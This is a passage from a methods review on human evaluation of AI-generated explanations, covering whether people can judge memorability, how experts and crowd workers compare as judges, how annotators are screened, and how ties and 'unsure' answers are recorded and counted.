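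Later papers describe this result differently. Undorf and Bröder (2021), in *Metamemory for pictures of naturalistic scenes*, write that the judgements did not correlate with memory, while Clark, Arriaga and colleagues report a negative correlation. The confusion comes from the original paper, where the heading is "Subjective judgments do not predict memorability" but the figure gives a correlation of −0.18. With 2,222 photographs, the margin of error is about 0.04, so "weakly negative" is the better description. Anyone relying on these judgements would pick the more memorable photograph in about 44% of pairs.

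*Understanding the Intrinsic Memorability of Images* (Isola, Parikh and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper on the same photographs, found a correlation of −0.19 between memory scores and ratings from ten people per photograph. Both papers used the same memory scores, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Memory aids for vocabulary

*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* provides the evidence closest to the analogy study, because its participants were trying to learn from the texts. Over three months, 45 students used a flashcard app to study words for a graduate admissions exam. An LLM had written two memory aids for each word. For example, an aid for "benevolent" might link it to "benefit" through a kind boss who gives employees benefits.

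A student who got a word wrong saw one of the two aids and rated it from 1 to 5. The app then repeated the word until the student typed the right definition, and counted the turns this took. When students got a word right, they saw both aids and picked the one they thought would help them learn best, or said the two were equal. The researchers collected 2,684 preferences, including choices, ratings and results from the turn counts.

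The table shows how often two of these measures favoured the same aid, leaving out ties. The last column gives the 95% interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Measures | Pairs | Favoured the same aid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 80 | 67.5% | 57–78% |
| Ratings and measured learning | 73 | 50.7% | 39–62% |
| Choices and measured learning | 59 | 40.7% | 28–53% |

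It is tempting to read 40.7% as proof that students choose the worse aid. But 59 pairs are too few for that. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.407 × 0.593 / 59) = 0.125

or 12.5 percentage points, so the interval includes the 50% that guessing would produce. The study found no detectable link between choices and learning, much as the plan study found little link between the plans people chose and the plans that helped them. It did not find a reverse link.

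A modest positive link could also have gone unnoticed. A typical pair had only three or four results of each kind, so the turn count for one aid often came from one or two students. If a slow learner happened to get the better aid, the worse one would appear more effective.

The researchers therefore also compared each student's rating of an aid with the number of turns that student needed. If students could tell which aids worked, higher ratings would go with fewer turns and the correlation would be clearly negative, but it was −0.06. Some words are harder than others whatever the aid, which could hide part of a real relationship.

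The turn counts also measure learning within one study session. An aid that quickly gets a student to the right definition may not be the one they remember on exam day.

### Better predictions

People did much better in the study of film quotes, *You had me at hello*. In its pilot, six people who had not seen the films picked the quote listed as memorable on IMDb 78% of the time. About 11,300 people later took the test online and averaged 72%, but nobody could check whether they had seen the films or looked up the answers.

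In one pair, "Half a million dollars will always be missed" and "I know the type, trust me on this" are spoken by the same character in *Jackie Brown*. Most readers will probably guess that IMDb lists the first as a quote. Listed quotes tended to use less common words and to make sense outside the film. These qualities may help a line catch on, which is different from people recognizing or recalling it.

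The IMDb list also reflects its users' judgement of which quotes are memorable, so the 72% partly measures how well people agree with each other. Such agreement doesn't establish that people can tell what they will remember, because they also share a mistaken idea of what makes a photograph memorable.

Undorf and Bröder provide stronger evidence that people can predict what they will remember. In their first experiment, 56 students looked at 96 scenes for one second each. After each scene, they predicted how likely they were to remember it on a later test, which is called a judgement of learning. They then did sums for three minutes and took a test that mixed the old scenes with 96 new ones.

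The researchers measured accuracy with gamma, which is calculated from pairs of scenes where a student later recognised one and missed the other. Leaving out pairs with equal predictions, gamma is the share in which the recognised scene had the higher prediction, minus the share in which it had the lower one. The average was 0.28, which means students were right in 64% of these pairs and wrong in 36%.

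Scenes were harder to recognise if they were in grey or came from categories that appeared often, and students took both features into account. These features don't explain all of the students' accuracy, because gamma was still between 0.19 and 0.35 among scenes of the same type.

These students did better than the people who judged Isola and colleagues' photographs because they were predicting their own memory during the task and could use a scale from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. Undorf and Bröder warn that the two kinds of judgement are too different to treat as equivalent. A pairwise question about memorability falls between them, because annotators predict their own memory but usually have no test to prepare for and may never learn whether they were right.

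People also predict their memory more accurately after a delay than immediately after studying (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*). This is probably because an explanation is still fresh just after reading, so people feel sure they will remember it. A day later, they can try to recall it and notice what they have forgotten.

Researchers could use this by asking annotators the memorability question the next day, without showing the texts again:

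*Yesterday you read two explanations of the heart. Which one could you explain better now, the one you read first or the one you read second?*

Some annotators won't remember which explanation came first, so they should also be able to say so or describe the explanation in their own words. Their answers would still be judgements, but of a memory that has had some time to fade.

### Why the guesses go wrong

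The identical-pair illusion is a clear example of a misleading cue. People study pairs of words and predict how well they will remember the second word when shown the first. They expect to do better with identical pairs, such as DOG–DOG, than with related pairs, such as CAT–DOG. *Testing the Identical Effect on Predicted and Actual Memory Through Pictorial Stimuli* (Besken and Filiz, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people remembered the identical pairs no better, and sometimes worse.

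Besken and Filiz ran three experiments with pictures, each with 24 to 26 participants. Participants saw a pair of pictures for four seconds, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to remember the second picture. Later, they saw the first picture and chose its partner from four options.

| Experiment | Identical: predicted | Identical: correct | Related: predicted | Related: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
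| 1 | 85 | 98% | 77 | 95% |
| 2 | 76 | 91% | 69 | 94% |
| 3 | 69 | 79% | 65 | 91% |

Participants predicted better memory for identical pairs in every experiment. They were roughly right in the first, where almost everyone remembered almost everything. In the third, they remembered far more related pairs than identical ones. One of the four options in that test was a rotated picture, which was probably easy to confuse with the identical one. Participants could not have allowed for this if they didn't know what the options would be. Annotators can't allow for how memory will be tested either if the memorability question is vague.

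One explanation for the illusion is fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in. People often assume that what is easy to read will be easy to remember. Participants did identify identical pairs faster, but their speed did not consistently predict their ratings. In an earlier study with words, people expected to remember identical pairs better before seeing them. Besken and Filiz conclude that beliefs about memory play the central role.

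Annotators could make both mistakes when they judge explanations of the heart. The comparison to a pump may seem memorable because it is familiar and quick to read. Annotators may also choose the comparison to a bus depot because they believe vivid writing is easier to remember.

Experts also have mistaken beliefs about what makes an image memorable. When Isola and colleagues asked 16 experts on human and computer vision, eight mentioned unusualness and seven beauty, but both had weak negative correlations with measured memorability (−0.12 and −0.29).

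The result for unusualness is surprising because distinctive sentences were easier to recognise. How strange a photograph looks may not match how much it differs from the others in the set.

### Memorable compared with what?

Simpson, Wixted and Brady (2026), in *Memorability as An Emergent Property*, argue that an item's memorability depends on how much it differs from the others that people see with it, and is not a property of the item itself. A tattooed face is easy to recognise among faces without tattoos, but not among 50 tattooed ones.

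They first showed that this could produce the usual results even when no item was memorable in itself. In a computer simulation of memory, they gave 1,600 items random, meaningless features and ran 10,000 recognition tests. Some items still consistently did better than others, and those that resembled the rest of the set tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.56).

The researchers then tried to reverse the rankings with real people. Each participant studied lists of 40 images. The lists included eight similar images for each image that had been highly memorable in earlier research, and none for each image that had been easy to forget. The earlier and new memorability scores had a correlation of −0.50, so the images that had been easier to forget now tended to be the more memorable ones.

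This manipulation was deliberately strong, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that images have some fixed memorability. Their experiments also didn't test text. However, Clark, Tuckute and colleagues found something similar with sentences. People were more likely to think they had already seen a new sentence if an earlier one had a similar meaning.

A single pairwise comparison can't reveal repetition across a whole set of texts, because the annotator sees only two of them. Suppose system A explains 40 of the 100 concepts by comparing them to pumps, pipes and valves, while system B uses a different kind of comparison every time. System A's explanations might win many of the pairs, but a student who reads all 100 may be unable to remember which pump went with which concept.

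### Can a model judge memorability instead?

Clark, Arriaga and colleagues asked three language models to estimate the memorability of words and sentences from 0 to 1. The prompt defined memorability carefully, including the risk of confusing one item with another. The estimates were essentially uncorrelated with the measured scores, and adding three examples to the prompt didn't help.

Training the models on the measured scores of 625 sentences made their estimates much better. The new estimates accounted for 45% to 49% of the variation in scores for the remaining sentences, compared with 32% for simple statistics such as distinctiveness and word frequency. The models could evidently pick up what makes a sentence easy to recognise, but asking them directly didn't reveal this.

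The models included GPT-4o mini and others that are now well behind the best, so newer ones might give better estimates without training. Researchers would need measured scores to check this. They would also need to retest a model trained on six-word sentences before using it to predict what readers recall from an explanation of the heart.

### A delayed test for the analogy study

*To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) is a useful model for testing readers after a delay. Its randomised experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, tested comparisons that explain unfamiliar numbers, such as describing 695,000 square kilometres as about the size of Texas. The comparisons improved comprehension, and the benefits lasted six weeks.

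For the analogy study, 100 readers could each read explanations of 12 concepts, six by system A and six by system B. Each reader would get only one explanation of any concept. The test would then have three steps:

1. Readers study the 12 explanations in random order, then do an unrelated task for a few minutes.
2. They answer questions from memory about six of the concepts, three from each system.
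3. A week later, they answer questions about the other six.

Readers in the memory test should see only one text of each pair because both explain the same thing. If someone reads one text that compares the heart to a pump and another that compares it to a bus depot, and can still describe the heart a week later, we can't tell which explanation helped. The second text would also have an advantage because it reviews what the reader has just learned. People who make the pairwise judgements should not take the memory test on the same concepts, because comparing two explanations closely makes them study the texts in a way ordinary readers don't.

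Each question should come up only once, because answering it strengthens the memory. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* used this approach with 60 students and 36 sentences such as "the teacher ate the bread". The students took three tests at different delays, each on a different set of 12 sentences.

The main question could be "How does the heart move blood around the body?" As with the helpfulness questions, someone should list the facts that a good answer needs before seeing either explanation. Answers that mention buses would show the scorer which system's explanation the reader saw, so a helper could replace each comparison with a neutral word before scoring. Readers can answer a separate question about what the explanation compared the heart to, but it should come last because thinking of the bus depot might help them recall the rest of the explanation.

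Researchers should tell readers to expect a follow-up, but not that it is a memory test, or some will take notes.

Suppose the share of correct answers is as follows, with 300 answers behind each figure:

| Explanations | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 78% | 40% |
| System B | 66% | 50% |

Both differences are larger than their margins of error, roughly seven and eight percentage points. Readers took in more of system A's text at first but remembered more of system B's a week later. Annotators who chose A as more memorable on the first day may have been responding to its clarity. Without the same-day test, researchers would see B's lead after a week but not that B had started behind.

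When every reader gets some explanations from each system, people with good memories and people who drop out before the second test affect both systems' results equally. But if pupils will get all their explanations from one system, Simpson and colleagues' argument is a reason to give each reader 12 explanations from the same system. Otherwise, B's variety could make A's repeated pumps easier to tell apart than they would be in class. This design needs more readers, because differences between people's memories no longer cancel out.

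Researchers can also use the test to check the annotators' choices, by comparing the concepts on which all three annotators chose system A with those on which all three chose B. If the choices predict memory, A's average score minus B's should be higher in the first group. If the difference is about the same in both groups, the test gives no evidence that the annotators knew which explanations people would remember. Checking each concept separately would give results as noisy as those for the vocabulary aids, since only about three readers would answer about each explanation after each delay.

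## Should experts, crowd workers or the intended readers judge?

The intended readers should judge relatability, because it depends on their own reaction to the text. More than one group should judge helpfulness, since readers miss mistakes and experts can be wrong about what helps readers. No group's judgements of memorability have yet been shown to replace a memory test.

### Three kinds of expertise

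An "expert" may know the subject, know how to write or teach, or have a lot of practice at the annotation task. A cardiologist, a biology teacher and someone who has judged thousands of texts could all count as experts in the analogy study, but they would notice different things.

The cardiologist would notice that the bus depot explanation leaves out the lungs, where blood picks up oxygen. Buses leave the depot full and come back empty, so a reader may conclude that the heart loads the blood with oxygen. But the cardiologist learned this decades ago and may no longer know what a beginner finds confusing or relatable. A teacher who has marked a lot of homework on the heart has a better idea. The practised annotator may know little about hearts or children, but reads both texts to the end and keeps the definition of the criterion in mind.

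Judging an analogy takes knowledge of both things it compares, as with the hobby analogies in Bernstein and Sibia's study. If an analogy explains the heart in terms of bus driving, a bus driver might spot a problem that a cardiologist would miss.

Knowing the subject and knowing how to teach should both help someone judge helpfulness, but neither makes them an authority on what another person relates to. It is unclear who would be an expert on memorability, because the vision experts whom Isola and colleagues asked were wrong about what makes a photograph memorable. Practice at annotation could help people judge all three criteria.

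Researchers use the word "expert" loosely. In the studies below it covers English teachers, people with a master's degree in any subject, and two graduate students.

### Can crowd workers tell better texts from worse ones?

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with English teachers as judges of short stories. It used 200 writing prompts, each with one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, an early language model. Three people scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. They were not asked to guess which stories were machine-written. GPT-2's stories were clearly worse, so the researchers tested whether annotators would score the human stories higher.

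The table shows how many points higher the human stories scored. The first row averages three rounds of crowd ratings for the human stories.

| Annotators | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Crowd workers, both stories together | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

Crowd workers barely distinguished between the two kinds of story until they saw them side by side. This is encouraging for pairwise studies, which always show both texts. Neither group found a clear difference in grammar, probably because GPT-2's grammar was good.

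The teachers' advantage may come partly from practice and effort. The same three teachers scored all 400 stories, whereas different crowd workers scored each batch. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most crowd workers scored only one or two. Many crowd workers also rushed. When Karpinska and colleagues removed everyone who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, they lost about 42% of the ratings. Researchers can find practised, careful judges without hiring teachers, although the teachers were not much more expensive, at $187.50 per 200 stories compared with $144 for the crowd.

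Agreement within each group depended on the question. On the relevance of GPT-2's stories, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 among teachers and 0.10 among crowd workers. On likability, the closest of the four criteria to relatability, it was close to zero in both groups (−0.07 and −0.01 for teachers, −0.04 to 0.11 for crowd workers). The teachers liked the human stories more on average, but despite their shared background in teaching English, they didn't agree on which ones they liked.

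### Who notices mistakes?

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji planted mistakes in answers to test which judges would notice them. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct, while others had spelling mistakes, bad grammar or factual errors, some as serious as recommending ten cups of coffee a day. Each kind came in a long form (about 100 words) and a short one (about 50).

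A group of 377 crowd workers compared the answers in 5,280 pairs. Twenty experts, who had master's degrees but were not specialists in the topics, compared 200 of the pairs. GPT-4 and Claude-1, both now very old, also acted as judges.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. As with Bradley-Terry strengths, two ratings imply how often one answer should beat the other:

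P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

The table applies this formula to their ratings, with a tie worth half a win.

| How often the first answer should win | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, against several major errors (both long) | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Correct but short, against long with several major errors | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |
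| Correct, against correct with bad grammar (both long) | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Correct and long, against correct and short | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |

In Wu and Aji's study, crowd workers slightly preferred a long answer full of errors to a short correct one. Wu and Aji describe human judges, especially crowd workers, as indecisive, partly because they chose ties more often than the models did. But the crowd workers responded more to length (67%) than to major errors (59%), so random clicking can't fully explain their choices. They seem to have noticed how much an answer said without checking whether it was true.

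Even when asked directly about accuracy, crowd workers barely favoured correct short answers over short answers with major errors. Their judgements produced ratings of 963 and 955 respectively, which imply nearly even odds in a comparison. For helpfulness, the ratings imply that crowd workers would prefer a long correct answer to a long answer with major errors 51% of the time, compared with 75% for experts.

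The experts' figures are less certain. Elo ratings all start at the same value and move apart as comparisons accumulate, so ratings from 200 comparisons probably understate the experts' preferences. Wu and Aji report very low agreement between the crowd and the experts (kappa 0.08) but don't report agreement within either group, so we can't tell how consistent the experts were with one another.

In one heading, they tell researchers to stop using crowd workers. That is reasonable advice for judging accuracy, but it may not apply to judging whether someone relates to a text. In the analogy study, a subject expert could check all 200 explanations for errors before anyone else judges them. The researchers could then correct or exclude false explanations, or report the error rate next to the win rates.

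### Do experts know how readers feel?

Experts can agree with each other about a text but disagree with its intended reader. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts and a larger group of crowd workers answered 21 questions between them, such as whether a reply validated the person's emotions.

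The experts agreed fairly well with each other, with a median kappa of 0.58 (a version that gives partial credit for near misses). Agreement between the crowd and the experts was lower, with a median of 0.33 across the 21 questions, although the paper's discussion gives 0.20. The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 questions.

In one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support rated the replies themselves. The experts' agreement with each other on this set averaged 0.60. But on six of the nine questions, the crowd workers' ratings were closer to the support-seekers' than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd workers and 0.11 for the experts.

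Kumar and colleagues warn that crowd workers and support-seekers may both have scored generously out of politeness. This kind of kappa penalises a rater who is consistently stricter, so shared generosity could explain much of the result. The result still shows that the experts' high agreement did not guarantee that they knew how a reply had felt to its recipient, but it doesn't show that crowd workers have special insight into what comforts people.

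Readers can also miss things that experts notice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (*What Users Cannot See*, 2026) collected GPT-5.6's replies to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model was more likely to endorse the poster's view of what had happened and who was to blame when it played a friend, and more likely to suggest another way of seeing things when it played a therapist. Lay annotators found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful, and a majority vote among them caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained annotators had both identified.

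Chi and colleagues didn't follow the people who wrote the posts, so we don't know whether the therapist's replies would have helped them more. The lay annotators may have been right about helpfulness, but they didn't notice something a clinician would want to consider.

### When experts and other readers pick different winners

The choice of annotators can reverse a result. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) collected very short stories from 59 people and 60 LLMs. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Annotators scored the stories from 1 to 5 and guessed whether a person or an AI had written them.

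| | Two experts | 96 non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity of human stories | 3.58 | 2.45 |
| Creativity of LLM stories | 2.33 | 3.65 |
| Correct guesses about the author | 94% | 81% |
| Agreement within the group (1 is perfect) | 0.62–0.90 | 0.43–0.71 |

The experts were graduate psychology students with experience of creative writing. They gave higher scores to stories that differed in meaning from the others, while the non-experts gave higher scores to stories with a wider variety of words. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that people without training see complex language as creative.

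Part of the gap may simply come from how much each group read. Each expert read 431 stories, while each non-expert read about 14. The LLMs repeated themselves, and phrases beginning "in the heart of" appeared dozens of times. Such a phrase may seem fresh to someone who reads 14 stories, but not to someone who reads 431. The experts could also almost always tell which stories came from an AI, and may have marked them down for it.

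The non-experts' scores may be the better guide if each reader will see only one story. But pupils who read all 100 explanations from one system, as they might in a school course, will, like the experts, notice the repetition.

*The Reader is the Metric* combines five earlier sets of ratings by 101 readers. Business students preferred the AI text in 57.6% of comparisons, literature students in 23.0%, and two groups of critics and writers in 13.1% and 2.2%. The groups also judged different texts, so expertise alone may not explain these differences. The business students compared a small model's text with that of average writers, whereas one group of critics compared LLM text with writing from *The New Yorker*.

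The analysis of reader profiles avoids part of this problem. The researchers trained a separate model for each reader to predict their preferences from 17 text features, then grouped readers by the features that mattered most. Most lay readers fell into a group for whom sentence structure and readability mattered more, while most critics fell into one for whom themes and changes of emotion did. The literature students were split between the two. Different texts could still make different features seem important, so the profiles are suggestive at best.

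Comparing experts with crowd workers is cleaner when both groups judge the same pairs. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. In 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other, as did the two experts. Even on these relatively easy pairs, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups ranked the six chatbots in the same order, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. A chatbot's win rate typically differed by about two percentage points between the groups.

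For general preference, the choice between experts and crowd workers may matter little when one system is well ahead, but it could change the result when two systems are close. It also matters a great deal to anyone who uses the individual judgements, for example as training data. Judgements of relatability probably depend more on who the judges are, as they did with annotators who knew cricket and those who didn't.

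Experts don't always agree with each other either. The two experts in Jha's data gave different answers on 50.1% of all pairs. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues found that experts comparing research reports agreed on 55.0% of pairs, counting it as a disagreement when one expert chose a winner and the other called a tie. Some experts cared most about citations, and others about whether every paragraph was relevant. Hwang and colleagues recommend specialists for questions that depend on detailed knowledge, and people from neighbouring fields for learning what general users would think.

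### Keeping 12 workers out of 200

Researchers who use crowd workers can screen them first. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) screened 200 experienced workers in the US to find people who could evaluate summaries reliably.

1. The workers read definitions and examples, then answered yes-or-no questions about three summaries, such as whether each was free of grammatical errors. The researchers compared the answers with their own. An attention check caught 62 workers, and only 26 of the 200 passed with at most one mistake per summary quality.
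2. Those 26 could take on ten longer tasks, with four summaries to score in each. Twelve finished.

The 12 then received a new job, comparing the information in different summaries, and eight completed it. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 among 276 workers who hadn't gone through the screening. Finding the 12 cost $514, or about $43 each.

High agreement didn't establish that the workers were right. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their scores and experts' scores was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65. The workers could therefore have disagreed strongly with the experts or matched them fairly well. The researchers acknowledge that their screening doesn't guarantee correct answers.

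Low agreement between crowds and trained annotators is common in other work too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers with the original human coders of 14 papers and found an average alpha of 0.199. LLMs agreed more with the original coders, but their alpha of 0.329 is still low.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that training doesn't close the gap between crowd workers and experts, because workers with an hour of training still fell short of the experts in one of their datasets. Their figures are more favourable to training than their conclusion is. The table shows kappa for the three questions in that dataset.

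| Did the reply... | Experts with each other (median) | Trained workers with experts |
|---|---|---|
| express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| explore the person's experiences? | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| show understanding? | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The trained workers did worse on only one question. The comparison slightly overstates how well they did, because the researchers compared them with the experts' median answer, which is steadier than any single expert's. No untrained group rated the same conversations, so we can't tell how much the hour of training contributed.

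### Does screening select people who think alike?

Screening for agreement may remove careless workers, but it may also remove careful people who see things differently. In the first stage of Zhang and colleagues' procedure, workers had to match the researchers' answers.

The objection is fairly weak for that study. Whether a summary repeats itself or contradicts the article usually has a right answer, so someone who disagrees is probably wrong. Zhang and colleagues also hired eight workers through CloudResearch, which does its own vetting. These workers reached an alpha of 0.513, and their scores correlated with those of the screened group. If agreement had come mainly from sharing the researchers' opinions, the CloudResearch workers should have agreed less.

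The objection is strong for relatability, because there are no right answers to test against. Suppose half of the available annotators share the researchers' background. A screening test has five questions about which text is more relatable, and people pass if they match the researchers on at least four. Those with the same background match on 80% of questions and the others on 40%. About 74% of the first group and 9% of the second will pass, so the first group will make up 89% of the annotators who remain.

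Suppose the first group chooses system B in 80% of judgements and the second group in 20%. Without screening, B would win 50% of the judgements. With screening, it would win 74%, and raw agreement would rise from 50% to 61%. The researchers would probably be pleased with the higher agreement, but it would come from replacing a divided audience with people like themselves.

For relatability, screening people only on questions with a right answer is safer. After reading the bus depot explanation, annotators could be asked what it compared the heart to. Anyone who can't answer probably hasn't read it, and anyone who can should stay, whichever text they prefer. Repeating some pairs is also safe, because it reveals guessing without penalising unusual tastes.

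Even a reading test can exclude the wrong people. If the explanations are for pupils who are still learning English, some pupils will fail the test because the text is too hard for them, and the study should record that difficulty. Researchers should therefore report how many people failed and whether they came mainly from one group.

Training carries a similar risk if researchers tell annotators which text in a practice pair is more relatable, because this teaches them the researchers' taste. Researchers can still explain what "relatable" means in the study or let annotators practise on a few pairs. For helpfulness, researchers can give better feedback by using pairs for which they already have learners' test results.

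### Matching annotators to each criterion

The table lists who can judge each criterion and how researchers can check the answers.

| Criterion | Who can judge it | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Relatability | Intended readers who have read both texts, whatever their taste | Results for each group of readers, and some repeated pairs |
| Helpfulness | Intended readers for what they can follow, teachers for what beginners find difficult, and subject experts for errors | A fact check before the judgements, and a test after readers use one text |
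| Memorability | No group reliably, though intended readers can say what they expect to remember | A memory test after a delay, with readers who saw only one text of each pair |

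## What should annotators do when they are unsure, and how is it counted?

Annotators who can't tell which text is better should be able to say so and give a reason. Researchers should report these answers separately instead of treating them as ties. An unsure answer is hard to use without a reason, because it can mean at least five things.

Suppose an annotator presses "unsure" when asked which explanation of the heart they would be more likely to remember in a week:

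| What the annotator means | What they might say | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| The texts are equal | "I'd remember the pump and the bus depot equally well" | Count a tie |
| Both texts are bad | "I'd forget both by tomorrow" | Report that neither system did well |
| The difference is too small to call | "The bus depot, maybe, but I wouldn't bet on it" | Ask more annotators |
| They lack the knowledge | "I don't know what a bus depot is" | Find out whether the intended readers know |
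| The question is unclear | "Remember the comparison, or how the heart works?" | Rewrite the question and ask again |

An answer is a tie only if the annotator would remember both texts equally well. Asking more annotators helps when the difference between the texts is small, but if the question is unclear, it only produces more answers from confused annotators.

### How instructions merge these answers

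Researchers usually offer fewer than five options, so annotators who are unsure for different reasons choose the same one. In *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, annotators could answer "both good" or "both bad", but only sparingly. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large study of multilingual evaluation, they had a single "both are equal" option. *Command A* used five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. When Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) checked an automatic scorer against human judgements in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, they offered A, B, tie and "both bad / cannot judge".

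The table shows where each kind of answer would probably end up.

| The annotator thinks | *Aya Model* | *PARIKSHA* | *Command A* | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are good and equal | Both good | A or B | Tie | Tie |
| Both are bad | Both bad | Both are equal | Tie | Both bad / cannot judge |
| The difference is tiny | A or B if possible | A or B | Slightly better, or tie | Tie |
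| "I can't judge this" | No separate option | Both are equal | No separate option | Both bad / cannot judge |
| The prompt makes no sense | Incomprehensible prompt | Both are equal | No separate option | Both bad / cannot judge |

In *PARIKSHA*, annotators who found both answers good had to pick the better one. They could choose "both are equal" if both answers were rubbish or they were unable to analyse them. A tie in that study therefore often means that the annotator thought both answers were poor, whereas *Aya Model* has a "both good" option, so the two studies' tie rates are not directly comparable.

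*Command A* gave annotators only one tie option, but they had already scored each answer from 1 to 5, so researchers can distinguish a tie between two terrible answers from a tie between two perfect ones. They can't identify the annotators who didn't know enough to judge.

In the study by Sun and colleagues, annotators chose "both bad / cannot judge" in 8.3% of 1,500 judgements, or about 124 times. Because the option combines two cases, we can't tell how many of these annotators saw two wrong answers and how many couldn't judge. The researchers counted all of these responses as ties when they measured how often annotators agreed with the automatic scorer (94.9%). That makes sense for two wrong answers, which the scorer also treats as equal. But an annotator who couldn't judge would also count as agreeing whenever the scorer found a tie. This probably didn't happen often, since annotators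 could see the correct answer, but memorability has no correct answer to show them.

Some instructions use the same option for ties and uncertainty. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), annotators had to choose "tie" if the responses seemed about the same or if they were unsure. Small changes in wording may also affect how often annotators choose a tie. The *Aya Model* guidelines borrow from *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, where annotators could "feel free" to answer "both good" or "both bad". The *Aya Model* wording is stricter, which could be enough to explain a lower tie rate.

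*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has separate options for "tie" and "both fail". The clearest instructions are probably in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a study of ideas for images. Annotators could call a tie only if the responses were similarly strong, similarly weak, or had advantages that cancelled out. They used a separate flag to report problems such as an ambiguous brief or missing text, and still chose A, B or tie where they could. But there was no obvious option for annotators who understood the question but didn't know enough to answer it.

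### Should annotators have to choose?

The main argument for forced choice is that people who feel unsure may still lean towards the better text. Another is that some tired or hurried annotators will press an unsure button without reading closely.

Suppose the 300 memorability judgements in the analogy study split into 120 for A, 90 for B and 90 unsure. If the researchers had removed the unsure button, those 90 answers would have gone to one of the two systems. The result depends on how people choose when they have to:

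| How the unsure annotators choose | Extra choices for A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| They have a real leaning, 60% towards A | 54 | 58% |
| They guess | 45 | 55% |
| They pick the explanation they liked, and 80% liked A | 72 | 64% |

Forced choice adds 90 useful answers if the annotators' leanings are real, but it adds noise if they guess. The halo effect is the worst case because it gives A its highest win rate. The researchers would see only one of these percentages and couldn't tell which case produced it.

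*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices can't reveal how many people saw no difference. Suppose annotators who see no difference choose at random, and the overall split is 60–40 in favour of A. Perhaps 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, or perhaps 20% prefer A, nobody prefers B, and 80% see no difference. Collecting more judgements wouldn't show which is true.

Forced choices can also make harmful training data. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, give an example from a widely used dataset. Two answers correctly say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5, but the dataset lists one as preferred. A model trained on this pair learns to avoid a good answer.

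Researchers can get most of the benefit of forced choice without hiding which answers are guesses. They can let annotators answer "unsure", then ask on the next screen which text they would pick if they had to, and report the two kinds of answer separately. The extra question makes answering "unsure" slower, so some annotators may avoid it. Asking annotators who choose A or B a quick question too, such as how confident they are, would solve that problem.

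### Small differences and low confidence

Many studies let annotators say that one text is "slightly better" or "much better". These answers record the size of the difference, not how sure the annotator is. An annotator may be certain that one text is slightly more memorable than the other, or suspect that it is much more memorable but not trust their own memory.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators chose the weakest grade of preference only when two responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, and the difference between them was minor or a matter of personal preference. This definition works for factual answers but not for relatability, where every difference is a matter of personal preference. A reader who loved the cricket explanation and found the other one dull would have to call the difference slight.

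*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also asked annotators to justify each preference in a sentence or two, which can show whether they were thinking of the right criterion. If both responses were too bad to be worth comparing, annotators could answer that neither was valid. Their justification then had to begin by calling one response "as unhelpful as" the other. Two unhelpful responses needn't be equally unhelpful, so this wording made annotators describe a pair as tied when they had only judged it not worth comparing.

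*Command A* combined strong and weak preferences when calculating win rates. It reports that distinguishing the two didn't change the ranking of the models, but that the graded scale helped annotators feel confident in their answers. Grades may therefore be worth collecting even if the analyst later ignores them.

When researchers also collect scores, annotators should be able to give equal ones easily. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), evaluators scored two texts side by side from 1 to 5 and were told that equal scores were "allowed and expected". Researchers comparing two systems can then use the gap between the scores as a graded preference.

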